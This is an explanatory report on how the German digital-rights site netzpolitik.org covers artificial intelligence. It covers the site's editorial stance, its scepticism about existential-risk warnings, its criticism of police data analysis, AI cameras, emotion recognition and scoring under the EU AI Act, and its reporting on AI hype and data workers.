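# netzpolitik.org on artificial intelligence: fundamental rights and existential risk

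## What is netzpolitik.org, and in what sense does it have a position on AI?

netzpolitik.org is a German-language news site about digital policy: how governments and companies shape the internet, and what that does to people's rights. A non-profit association in Berlin publishes it, and donations pay for nearly all of it. The site writes about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly as something that authorities and large companies use on people, or build at other people's expense. Its commentaries have little patience with warnings that AI might one day escape human control. Whether this adds up to a position, and whose position it would be, depends on how the newsroom works and who writes in it.

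### From one-man blog to newsroom

Markus Beckedahl, a net activist and entrepreneur, began blogging on the site in 2002, according to *Die Netzweltverbesserer* (Peteranderl, 2018), a profile in the trade magazine *Journalist*. An older self-description, preserved in the company database Motherbase, dates the site's reporting from 2004. The two dates may both be right, since Beckedahl ran the blog as a sideline in its first years.

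In 2015 Germany's federal prosecutor general investigated Beckedahl and his colleague Andre Meister for suspected treason, because the site had published documents on the domestic intelligence service's plans to expand mass surveillance. After public protests, the prosecutors dropped the case, having concluded that the documents contained no state secret.

Supporters sent more than 100,000 euros within ten days to cover possible legal costs, and the site used donations from that time to enlarge a very small newsroom. By 2018, Peteranderl reports, 16 people shared ten full-time posts, and all editors earned the same salary. Advertising and job listings brought in about a fifth of the income in 2016, but the site now carries no advertising. *Unsere Einnahmen und Ausgaben und Druck im Kessel* (2026), its report for the third quarter of 2026, puts donations at 218,843 euros, including one gift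 of 15,000 euros, or almost 96 percent of income.

Anna Biselli and Daniel Leisegang took over from Beckedahl in August 2022 and have led the newsroom together since then, according to a notice under the site's *Schlagwort* (keyword) for Leisegang. The Wikipedia article *Netzpolitik.org* still named both as editors-in-chief in March 2026. Beckedahl started a separate centre for digital rights and democracy in 2025, according to the biographical note to Beckedahl (2026), in *Jenseits der Plattformlogik*. His older statements explain where the site's editorial approach comes from, but he no longer decides what it publishes.

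### A stance on rights, none on AI as such

The site openly takes sides. Its self-description on *netzpolitik.org in English* says, "We see ourselves as a journalistic website, but we are not neutral," and declares a commitment to digital freedom rights and their political implementation. The German donations page, *Spenden* (2023, since updated), similarly says that the editors have a stance, do not claim neutrality, and report factually.

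Beckedahl gave the reasoning in an interview with the Luxembourg magazine forum (2016). He called journalistic objectivity an illusion and said that the site reports subjectively, from the perspective of digital civil rights. It generally follows the German press code but departs from it in places. Its articles need not include every side, and it deliberately mixes opinion with reporting and tells readers so. Beckedahl thought this more transparent than the practice of newsrooms whose staff keep quiet about their own backgrounds and networks. Two years later, Chris Köver, an editor who had come from *Wired*, similarly told Peteranderl that everyone brings political convictions to the job and that what matters is how openly they handle them.

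This is a reasonable defence of having a viewpoint but a weaker one of leaving sides out, because a reader who knows the author's values still cannot tell which facts are missing. This problem matters more for a contested empirical question, such as how likely a catastrophe is, than for a question of values.

Because of the site's declared stance, its writers ask what a new technology does to privacy, equal treatment and free expression, and who can be held to account. The English self-description lists data corporations, security agencies, education, media and the environment as fields that the site watches critically, but does not mention AI. The site's stated aim is to put technological change "in the service of freedom, solidarity and the common good".

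These statements leave open whether AI is useful, whether advanced systems will remain under control, and whether present violations of rights matter more than the possible end of humanity. One could even use the same standard to argue for emphasizing human extinction, since the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both protect life, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would end every other right as well. If the site nonetheless gives such scenarios little coverage, it must be because of further beliefs, for instance that the scenarios are improbable or that the people who spread them have something to gain.

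The newsroom's way of working also makes a single official line on AI unlikely. In 2016, anyone with writing access could choose topics freely within digital policy, while the permanent staff covered daily news. In 2018, editors still chose their own topics, though a colleague now read each text before publication. A shared outlook can still develop without being imposed, because the site gave access only to people it knew and trusted.

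Dependence on donations probably pushes the site in the same direction. The editor Constanze Kurz said a 2018 survey of more than 3,000 readers showed an audience with an activist bent. When *forum* asked whether reliance on donors created obligations, Beckedahl answered that readers' trust left the site free to cover unfashionable subjects. Asked about campaign language that might frighten people, he said that nobody is interested in positive news, and that one has to convey urgency without overdoing it. The fundraising slogan of autumn 2026 translates roughly as "The house is on fire. We're going in." The site's commentators accuse AI companies of profiting from alarm. They may be right, but the site also makes its living by raising alarm, though on a far smaller scale.

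### The terms of the dispute

Fundamental rights (*Grundrechte*) are rights that bind the state under the German constitution and the EU Charter, such as privacy, equal treatment and free expression. They are at issue in Berlin, where the Left party and the Greens have asked the constitutional court to review the city's police law, Glismann (2026) reports in *Linke und Grüne ziehen vor den Verfassungsgerichtshof*. Their application challenges AI video surveillance in public places, mass biometric matching on the internet and the training of AI systems with police data, among other powers. The dispute is over whether the state may analyse people who have given the police no reason to look at them, such as someone crossing a square under one of these cameras.

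Several practices come up often in this part of the coverage. Predictive policing uses data to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it. Emotion recognition software infers feelings or intentions from faces, voices or bodies. Scoring gives people a number that affects how an authority or company treats them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it, along with data protection law, in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

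Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects. German newspapers covered a version of it in September 2026, when heads of technology companies warned that AI could wipe out humanity. In *Panikmache der KI-Firmen*, a commentary in the Berlin daily *taz*, Schmollack (2026) suspected a marketing strategy more than a real danger. Such warnings usually involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, and loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Loss of control need not end in extinction, because a runaway system could do limited damage, or serious damage that people survive.

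Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. People can object to the death of everyone now alive without a theory about distant generations, though critics often treat longtermism as the source of all concern about extinction.

AI hype, finally, means exaggerated claims, whether hopeful or fearful, about what AI can do or soon will do. A commentator can use the term to group promises of an economic miracle with predictions of doom. But calling a fearful claim hype doesn't show that it is exaggerated, which is the point in dispute.

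### Who is speaking

A text on netzpolitik.org may come from an editor, a columnist, an outside contributor or the organisation itself, and readers who quote "the site" tend not to distinguish between them. The organisation publishes very little in its own name, mainly financial reports and fundraising appeals. These represent the organisation's views, but they discuss rights and surveillance in general terms.

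Staff write the news reports and some of the commentaries. Tomas Rudl's *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* (2026) ("Irresponsible AI Panic") carries the label "Ein Kommentar", so it gives one staff member's opinion. Editors take turns writing a weekly review as a letter to readers. In *Die Woche, in der Sachsen ihren Landtag zur Vernunft riefen* (2026), one of these letters, Schwarzbeck calls the surveillance powers in Saxony's police bill an "excess". Columnists write under a standing title and speak for themselves. In *Aufruf zu digitalem Ungehorsam* (2026), an instalment of the column "Breakpoint", Siepmann imagines a state security officer watching her living room through a small window and lists the books and words she would then avoid.

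Guest articles carry the byline "Gastbeitrag". Guests cannot be treated as spokesmen for the editors, because some of their views contradict each other. Matthias Spielkamp's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* (2026) ("Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Natural Event") belongs to the same September debate as Rudl's commentary and leans the same way. An older page under the *Schlagwort* for AI lists a guest author who would rather think about the collective human intelligence behind AI, and its possibilities, than about a monster of capitalist growth. In a 2026 interview, however, two activists say that they do not want AI in their "liberated world" at all.

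Interviews need the same care, because the views in them belong to the interviewees. Two experts on the Israeli military's Lavender system, which helps to select human targets, demand its immediate shutdown, for example. In a podcast from autumn 2026, Aline Blankertz and Malte Engeler explain why they reject AI and also criticise the digital rights scene, to which netzpolitik.org belongs. The choice of guests and interviewees indicates something about what the editors find worth hearing, but it does not prove that they agree.

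### A count of 67 articles

The site's keyword (*Schlagwort*) pages for "Künstliche Intelligenz" give a rough idea of what it writes about. Four archived pages hold 67 items and cover roughly January to spring 2025, November 2025 to early 2026, spring to the end of July 2026, and September to November 2026. The table gives each item one main theme, based on its title and teaser. Data centres have their own row because they would otherwise have inflated "other". Asylum procedures and similar official decisions are counted under welfare and health.

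| Main theme | Early 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | Spring and summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and corporate power | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| EU law and policy | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Welfare, health data and public administration | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Data centres and environment | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Policing and surveillance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| False or abusive content | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
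| Catastrophe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| All items | 14 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 67 |

Labour and corporate power is the largest named theme, with three times as many items as policing. The low figure for policing is surprising given the site's reputation, but it is partly due to gaps in the sample. For example, the report on Berlin's police law dates from late August 2026, a month that none of the four pages covers. Only two items concern catastrophe or the ideas behind it, Rudl's commentary and a report on a talk about longtermism, and both attack the people who raise the subject. A report on a United Nations panel is almost a third, since its caption cites the UN Secretary-General as saying that states will lose all control over AI unless they agree on common rules. It is counted under "other", with military AI and a papal encyclical, because its main theme is global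 regulation.

Tone is harder to count than themes. Twelve of the 67 items are recognisable as opinion: six labelled commentaries, four columns, an essay and a rejoinder. Five are interviews and two are podcast episodes. The other 48 have no such label, yet the teaser for one of them accuses the federal government of giving in to the interests of the tech giants. The site now labels some opinion, but the mixture that Beckedahl described in 2016 persists. Seven teasers refer to "so-called" artificial intelligence, a small sign of distance from the industry's vocabulary.

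These counts are approximate, since several items could go in another row and an article's full text may have a different emphasis from its teaser. The archived copies date from three different days between 26 August and 19 November 2026, the periods are inferred from the headlines, and several months of 2025 are missing. The count also omits some articles because they carry only the English keyword, *Schlagwort: Artificial Intelligence*. It includes Rudl's commentary from the September 2026 debate but not Spielkamp's. Correcting for these gaps is unlikely to raise the number of items on catastrophe from two to anywhere near fifteen.

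News sites follow events, so a low article count does not show that netzpolitik.org has weighed the risk and reached a judgement on it. Three of the five data centre articles in autumn 2026, for example, concern a single weekend of protests. A police bill has a text and a date for the vote, so a reporter can cover it week after week. There are no comparable events to report on human extinction, so even a newsroom that took the danger seriously would probably write about police bills more often.

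## What does it object to in predictive policing, emotion recognition and scoring?

Much of the site's recent writing on AI and the police concerns laws that German states have just passed or are about to pass. The tag (*Schlagwort*) page for automated data analysis alone lists 19 items, nearly all on police powers. They cover several techniques that tend to get lumped together in political debate: forecasting crime, searching across police databases, and classifying what people do in front of a camera. An objection to one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

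### Forecasts of places and persons

Place-based forecasting software searches recorded offences for patterns, such as burglars often returning to a street within days of a first break-in, and marks areas and times for extra patrols. Person-based forecasting gives individuals a risk score based on police records, contacts or other personal data, and officers then decide whom to watch.

AlgorithmWatch's *Predictive Policing*, an explainer from a group that studies automated decisions, argues that such methods often discriminate, fall short of their promises and lack a legal justification. Discrimination can arise without anyone intending it. For example, people in two neighbourhoods may use drugs equally often, but the police made more arrests in one of them last year. Software trained on arrests sends more patrols there. Those patrols search more people and find more drugs, so the new records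 seem to confirm the forecast and justify still more patrols. *Ich weiß, was du nächsten Sommer getan haben wirst*, a paper on Austria by Adensamer and Klausner (2019), lists a lack of awareness of discriminatory structures among the problems.

This feedback loop is strongest for offences that come to light only when officers look for them, such as drug possession. It is weaker for burglary, the main target of the German forecasting programs of the 2010s, because victims usually report it regardless of patrols. It is hard to establish whether those programs prevented break-ins, because burglary rates also change for other reasons and a successful patrol prevents the offence that would have confirmed the forecast. *Vor die Lage kommen* (Knobloch 2018), a study of predictive policing in Germany, has a chapter on measuring its effects.

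Forecasts in this narrow sense seem to be a small part of the site's recent coverage. One report, tagged as predictive analytics, covers the European Commission's new anti-terror strategy, which relies heavily on AI analysis and prediction. The report's teaser refers to a "digital crystal ball". The joke depends on the assumption that the predictions do not work, which would need separate evidence.

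### Platforms that search across police databases

Police forces keep case files, vehicle records and witness statements in separate systems. A data platform such as Gotham, from the US company Palantir, can combine these records without predicting anything. An officer who enters a name or phone number can quickly see linked people, addresses and events.

The main objection is that such a search could by itself make targets of witnesses and whistleblowers, who end up in police databases too. Franziska Görlitz of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which brings fundamental rights cases to court, makes this point in heise online's *Police Data Analysis*. Görlitz adds that nobody can trace how the results came about, and describes the platforms as extremely complex predictive policing. That stretches the term, although software that ranks people by their links to suspects comes close to making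 forecasts about individuals. Constanze Kurz, the netzpolitik.org editor who writes much of its police coverage, issued the warning with Görlitz, so she both campaigns and reports on this subject.

The Federal Constitutional Court set the legal limits on 16 February 2023, in a ruling on the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg. It held that automated data analysis interferes with informational self-determination (a person's right to decide how others use their data), separately from the original collection of the data. The severity of the interference depends on the amount and kind of data and on the methods that the law allows. Legislatures may permit far-reaching analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only where facts point to a sufficiently concrete danger. A lower threshold can be enough if they restrict the data and the methods. The court found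 both laws unconstitutional because they set too few limits, but it did not forbid analysis platforms.

Since then, the argument has been about whether new laws keep to these limits. Humanistische Union's *Lex Palantir gefährdet Grundrechte* lists 13 organisations, including Amnesty International and Pro Asyl, that have signed a statement against federal plans. netzpolitik.org has reported that North Rhine-Westphalia's data protection commissioner doubts that the state's rules are lawful, and that experts expected Saxony-Anhalt's rules to fail in the constitutional court. These opinions come from qualified people, but no court has yet adopted them.

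Baden-Württemberg amended its police law in November 2025 to allow the use of Palantir, as Verfassungsblog's *Patchwork Policing* (2025) records. According to netzpolitik.org's teasers, the Greens agreed in exchange for a larger Black Forest national park, and an "experimentation clause" also opens police data to commercial companies. The state's Green members voted in a July 2026 ballot to stop using the software, as ntv's *Urabstimmung* (2026) also reported, but Cem Özdemir, the state's Green premier, kept the contract. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trotz NRW-Ausstieg* has since reported that North Rhine-Westphalia is leaving Palantir, while Baden-Württemberg wants the system ready this year and is examining alternatives.

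In its report on the Green revolt in North Rhine-Westphalia, headlined "Palantir no, data analysis yes", netzpolitik.org complains that the party's debate is almost entirely about the company and hardly about the method. This is consistent with the court's reasoning, since a witness has the same reason to object to the analysis whoever wrote the software. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a separate problem. Verfassungsblog's *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (2026) explains that police forces with complicated, decades-old systems like the platform because it is ready to use, but may then find it hard to leave.

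Saxony's new law separates the two issues, because it provides for a platform that should work much like Gotham but come from another supplier. Pitz (2026) reports in *Landtag ermöglicht massive Überwachung in Sachsen* that the state parliament passed the law on 24 June 2026 by 60 votes to 53. It also allows the police to match faces and voices with internet data, follow people across several cameras, recognise their faces and behaviour, and secretly scan number plates. Schwarzbeck, in the weekly letter before the vote, described a "mega-database" from which a chatbot could generate lists of suspects. Verfassungsblog's *Allwissende Polizei?* (2026), a legal critique of the plans, warns that they let the police intervene before there is a concrete danger and that they move important decisions from parliament to the administration.

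Pitz presents the case of the law's supporters fairly. Albrecht Pallas of the Social Democrats argued that the police have to evaluate ever more data in ever less time, which people can't do by hand, and that no other state regulates police AI in such detail. Interior minister Armin Schuster called the law a well-founded balance between security and civil rights, in line with other states. Some of the powers also need a judge's approval, though the anti-fascist network "Leipzig nimmt Platz" says that police have got around such requirements before. The Saxon government's press service, Medienservice Sachsen, notes that the state's constitutional court had set a deadline of 30 June 2026 for rewriting parts of the old law, which explains the timing better than it explains the new AI powers. In an earlier report, *CDU, SPD und BSW wollen Überwachung in Sachsen ausweiten*, Pitz (2026) judged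 that the compromise between the three parties had softened little.

At a hearing in Baden-Württemberg in October 2025, the state's police chief and most of the invited experts also favoured closing "capability gaps", according to Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist research group. The group also reports complaints that critics were left out. *Dumm und blind ohne USA*, a commentary in Stuttgarter Zeitung, calls the resistance to Palantir overdone. Looking through several databases one after another takes time, so faster searches are a plausible benefit, but supporters would need figures to show that this would prevent many crimes.

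### Cameras that classify behaviour

The site has followed behaviour-detecting cameras most closely at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in Berlin. *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) explains how the system of about 30 cameras works. Software lays a kind of stick figure over each person, describes the figure's pose and movement as a list of numbers, and compares these with its training data. It also examines the rest of the picture for context. If the software rates a scene as likely enough to be relevant to the police, a monitor lights up in the control room, and the officer on duty decides whether to send a patrol.

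Mannheim has used similar software since 2018 and lists 15 behaviours for it to distinguish. Some are violent, such as hitting, kicking and strangling. Others, such as dancing and hugging, are included so that the software can tell harmless scenes from dangerous ones. Berlin has no such list, and Schwarzbeck calls the choice of movements a black box. heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* has "loitering without reason" in its headline and reports plans for cameras at other crime hotspots and around the city hall and parliament. *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen* (Kurz, 2026) reports that a specification that became public in September describes fixed and mobile cameras that would scan everything moving near vulnerable buildings, perhaps together with drone footage.

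Supporters say that the stick figures protect privacy. Schwarzbeck concedes that the software probably does ignore faces, skin colour and tattoos, but objects that a person's way of moving is unique. That makes identification possible in principle, though someone would have to store and compare movement patterns. In *Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet*, Kurz (2026) interviews Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, who is also worried about the loss of anonymity. Kamp criticised the project but was also sceptical about requiring her own authority to check the technology, so independent oversight may be harder to arrange than critics suggest.

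Human review is the authorities' main safeguard against mistakes, and its value depends on how many false alarms the reviewers face. Suppose, with illustrative numbers that do not come from Berlin, that 10 of 100,000 passers-by are attackers, and that a detector catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would produce about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall to 0.01 percent. The share of correct alarms would be higher if the police looked for something more common, such as scuffles outside bars.

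An officer can dismiss most false alarms by looking at the screen. The harm comes from those that lead to street checks, which Schwarzbeck describes as potentially humiliating and sometimes violent. He expects officers to order checks too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to trust software output. But an officer who has seen a hundred false alarms for every true one might instead learn to ignore the monitor, and the system would then have little effect, good or bad. Kottbusser Tor is a weapons-ban zone where police may check people without suspicion, so an officer can send a patrol without first recognising a crime on the screen.

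After eight years of testing, Mannheim should have evidence of what the technology achieves. Schwarzbeck (2025) visited the city for *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* and reported that it worked badly. Kurz (2026) writes in the commentary *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* that the city's police have staged 2,000 fights and other scenes to train the software and want 10,000, although evidence of any benefit is still missing. Staging the scenes makes sense because real assaults are too rare to supply enough footage, but officers following a script may not move like drunk people at night. The missing evidence counts against extending the cameras to more cities, since the authorities want the power and have had years to test it, but it does not prove that the cameras are useless.

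The Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats, who were exploring a coalition in Berlin in October, have agreed on an evaluation of the city's video surveillance in 2028, with the police taking part. The evaluation will have to cover more than the square at Kottbusser Tor. If dealers and drug users move a few streets away, recorded crime at the square will fall and the cameras will look successful. *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* ("displacement of the weakest"), which Schwarzbeck (2026) wrote with Rika Baack after the cameras began operating permanently, presents the views of a data protection advocate, a drug user, two social workers and two people who run businesses there.

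The site's commentaries go further in their opposition than its reports do. When the Bundestag approved AI cameras at railway stations in the summer of 2026, a commentary headlined "Unworthy of a Democracy" said that automated surveillance tools have no place in a democracy. On that view, neither a better detector nor a good result in 2028 would make the cameras acceptable.

### Reading emotions from faces

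Emotion recognition software typically finds a face in a picture, tracks points such as the corners of the mouth and assigns a label such as "angry" or "happy". It learns from examples that people have labelled, so it learns which faces observers call angry. Usually nobody has checked what the people in the pictures felt.

Peters (2021), in *Emotionserkennung mittels künstlicher Intelligenz*, a briefing from the German parliament's technology assessment office, traces the idea to the late 1960s. Psychologists had mostly regarded facial expressions as a product of culture, until studies by Paul Ekman and others found that people in different cultures show emotions in similar ways. But even if people often scowl when they are angry, they also scowl when they concentrate or have the sun in their eyes, so a scowl need not mean anger. The recitals of the AI Act mention similar doubts, noting that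 expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, states more bluntly in *Forbudt brug af AI* that AI cannot reliably infer people's feelings from data.

The EU nonetheless paid for a lie detector for its borders. According to a briefing from the Austrian parliament, Parlament Österreich, developers in the iBorderCtrl project built a system to analyse tiny facial movements of travellers from outside the EU. A nervous face is weak evidence of a lie, and if few travellers lie, most of such a system's alarms will be false.

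The site's record on emotion recognition is thin. None of the 19 items on automated data analysis or the 17 from autumn 2026 under the AI tag (*Schlagwort*) mentions it in a title or teaser. The clearest statement dates from the AI Act negotiations, when Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* published a document from the final talks to show what governments had wanted to push through, including emotion recognition, the sorting of people by ethnicity and the analysis of recorded video for biometric features. Henning objects to governments keeping such uses available. The document is good evidence of what they wanted, but not of how they later used the technology.

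The reports on Berlin's cameras raise a similar doubt about inferring a person's state of mind from their body. *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) includes a photograph of a man standing behind his mattress at Kottbusser Tor. According to the caption, the system has to register him as soon as he lies down again. A stick figure on the ground may represent someone who is asleep, drunk or seriously ill. Detecting a punch only requires recognising a movement, but reporting loitering "without reason" would require guessing at an intention.

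### Credit scores and official decisions

A credit score is a forecast of how likely a person is to pay. An agency calculates it by comparing the person's data with the records of people whose payment history it knows. Schufa, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells such scores to banks and other companies.

The case that reached the EU's Court of Justice began with a woman who wanted to know how Schufa had scored her. The law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024) recounts that Schufa disclosed the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to give details. Schufa also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. In October 2018 the woman complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice in October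 2021.

The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score is already an automated decision if the clients rely heavily on it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) explains. EU data protection law forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, and the court left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law contains a valid one. Scoring therefore remains legal under certain conditions. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), published by the Court of Justice of the EU, also stresses this. The ruling closes a gap that left customers without an explanation from either side, because the agency says that the bank decided and the bank says that it followed the score.

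Recent articles on the site focus more on decisions by authorities, especially in asylum and visa cases. A government bill would allow migration offices to use AI to monitor their procedures and to check applicants' statements against public information online. In the explanation printed by the Bundestag, the government says that staff keep full responsibility for each decision and that automated procedures neither replace their legal assessment nor bind them. The federal integration commissioner welcomes the plans, according to the *Schlagwort* page for that office, while human rights organisations warn of discrimination and speak of "decisions about human lives".

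In the teaser of a second article, on dozens of organisations that oppose the bill, netzpolitik.org asks whether officials or algorithms will decide on asylum in future. That exaggerates, since the bill leaves the decision with officials. But the Schufa ruling suggests why the government's assurance may not be enough. If an overworked official nearly always follows the software's result, the software has in effect made the decision. The ruling concerned a credit score, and whether it applies to a migration office's internet checks is open. The Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz (2026), a data protection association, objects that the bill does not guarantee effective human control, requires no independent outside checks for discrimination and ignores the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

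Pro Asyl, a refugee rights organisation, wants the government to withdraw the bill and points to Dutch visa software that rates cases by factors including nationality and sex. It also cites the migration office's answer to a freedom of information request that Anna Biselli, now one of the site's two editors-in-chief, filed in 2019 about tests of voice-analysis software. Tech Policy Press' *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns* also draws on the site's analysis of the draft, so the site's journalists have contributed evidence as well as opinions to this debate.

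The best-known European example of scoring going wrong in welfare also comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, after using a risk model that took nationality into account to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks. The government resigned over this in January 2021. Officials were involved throughout, which is a reason to ask what human review consists of before relying on it.

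### What Article 5 of the AI Act bans

Article 5 lists the uses of AI that the EU forbids. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus left the three bans discussed below unchanged.

| Use | Banned | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Place forecasts, and support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
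| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses there, and uses elsewhere, including by police and at borders |
| Scoring | Scores for social behaviour or personal traits that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context | Credit scores from relevant financial data, and official assessments for a lawful purpose |

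The German wording of the policing ban, which Taylor Wessing reproduces, includes the word "ausschließlich" (solely), so a police force can escape the ban by adding other relevant evidence to a profile. A platform that finds links between files, or a camera that detects a punch, usually falls outside the ban altogether.

The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, which is the exception that Henning's document foreshadowed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* emphasises that the Act does not prohibit all such systems. A border authority may still use software to try to judge whether a traveller is lying, although an employer may not use it to judge whether a worker is cheerful. The Act normally requires those who use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, but makes an exception where the law permits the system for detecting crime. Limiting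 the ban in this way is hard to defend on scientific grounds, because faces are no easier to read at a border than in an office. Supporters could argue that security justifies more risk, but that argument holds only if the tool works.

Many of the uses that remain legal count as high-risk, including creditworthiness checks, decisions on public benefits and several uses in policing and asylum. For these uses, the Act gives providers and authorities duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. It originally set these duties for August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus proposed to postpone them. The strongest limits on data platforms and behaviour-detecting cameras therefore still come from constitutional law, and the application by the Left and the Greens against Berlin's police law will test how far those limits reach.

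## How does it link enthusiasm for AI to the power of technology companies?

Much of the site's coverage of labour and corporate power rests on the argument that exaggerated claims about AI bring companies money and political favour. On this view, both strengthen the few companies that can afford the largest systems, while much of the burden falls on people whom customers never see.

### How fear could sell a product

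An early version of this argument appears in a June 2023 commentary, "Gegen den KI-Hype: Die große Science-Fiction-Show" ("Against the AI Hype: The Great Science Fiction Show"). Its teaser describes the hype as a staged deception meant mainly to bring in money. *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* (Fersen 2026), a reply published by the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a political circle, quotes the commentary's claim that AI hype is the best marketing tech companies could wish for. Fersen thinks this sentence still sums up the German debate.

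A company's warnings about its own product can also advertise it. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to be extremely capable, so an investor who believes the warning has a reason to buy shares, and a government that believes it has a reason to invite the company's boss to talks. Another commentary from 2023 gave an unusually direct example. Sam Altman, who was building AI as the head of OpenAI and warning about its dangers, was also promoting Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency that was supposed to provide a basic income and protect people from those dangers.

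Calling this a staged deception goes too far without evidence that the people giving the warnings don't believe them. The economic part of the argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a sincere warning can raise a company's value just as well.

Money brings power in AI because computing is expensive. When OpenAI sought ten billion dollars, netzpolitik.org explained that anyone who wants to develop very large models needs computing power and capital, and that OpenAI, once a non-profit alternative, was becoming one of the world's most valuable start-ups. It later reported that researchers were disappointed because OpenAI, fearing competitors, kept secret how it made GPT-4. Secrecy makes exaggeration easier, since outsiders cannot check the company's claims. But the high cost of computing would favour rich companies even if everyone described AI soberly, so hype probably speeds up the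 concentration of power more than it causes it.

The site's climate coverage explains more specifically how companies exaggerate AI's benefits. Glismann (2026), in *Big-Tech erklärt das Problem zur Lösung*, reports on an AlgorithmWatch study of the industry's climate promises, which found weak evidence that AI helps the climate and clear evidence of damage. According to the study, companies lump different technologies together as "AI" without accounting for energy-hungry generative AI. A small program that improves a wind forecast can then make a data centre for chatbots look green. This criticism is stronger than a remark about motives because readers can check which system produced which saving.

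### Data workers

Before software can recognise a cat, people have to label many pictures of cats. Others correct a chatbot's answers or remove violent material. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist, described their working conditions to Dachwitz in the 2024 interview *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*. Most get paid per task, and hourly earnings can be as low as 2 dollars in Kenya and 1.70 dollars in Argentina. Secrecy agreements forbid them to discuss the work, and some did not look for a therapist or lawyer because they had heard this would break the agreement. When something goes wrong, the technology company can blame the outsourcing firm that employs the workers.

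Miceli also described Syrian refugees who labelled satellite images for surveillance drones and suspected the pictures showed the region they had fled. In Germany, a content moderator at the outsourcing firm Telus in Essen suffered retaliation after testifying in the Bundestag about working conditions.

Miceli launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers question their own colleagues and publish the results as essays, podcasts or comics. According to the project, 19 workers in countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany have done this research. They can get answers that an outside academic would not, but workers who volunteer may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. Miceli also cites a World Bank estimate of 154 to 435 million data workers. That range covers all online gig workers, including designers and programmers, so the number of data workers must be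 lower.

In BMZ Digital's *5 Questions for…Joan Kinyua*, the Kenyan activist says that she began labelling data in 2017 and had to reach 95 percent accuracy every day. A score of 94 percent meant no bonus and a compulsory Saturday shift. BehanBox's *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery* (2026) adds burnout, trauma and a lack of social security to her account. Kinyua is the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, according to the AI Now Institute. In her interview with netzpolitik.org, she explained why she does not count on trade unions and why German carmakers share responsibility.

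Other reporting supports much of this. 404 Media reports that Sama, a labelling company with offices in Nairobi that has worked for Meta and OpenAI, has been sued repeatedly over low pay and post-traumatic stress. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) quotes a former moderator whose employer repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months at a time, without stable income.

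Miceli asks why companies with billions in revenue do not pay more, and rejects the question of whether 2 dollars an hour is a lot in Kenya. Miceli's question is a fair one about justice, but local wages still matter for judging whether a worker would be better off without the job. The secrecy and the lack of psychological help are bad regardless of the wage.

The evidence that data workers face hardship is stronger than the evidence linking that hardship to AI hype. Social media companies outsourced moderation long before the chatbot boom, and an industry that didn't exaggerate could also buy the cheapest labour. Hype matters mainly because it makes AI systems seem to run by themselves, which hides the workers from customers and legislators. "We are the intelligence, but we are invisible," said an American data worker at the launch of Data Workers United, a new global network. Dachwitz (2026),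 in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that more than a hundred people joined the online launch in late November and that the network plans a world congress for autumn 2027. Its money comes from the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam.

### Which uses are acceptable?

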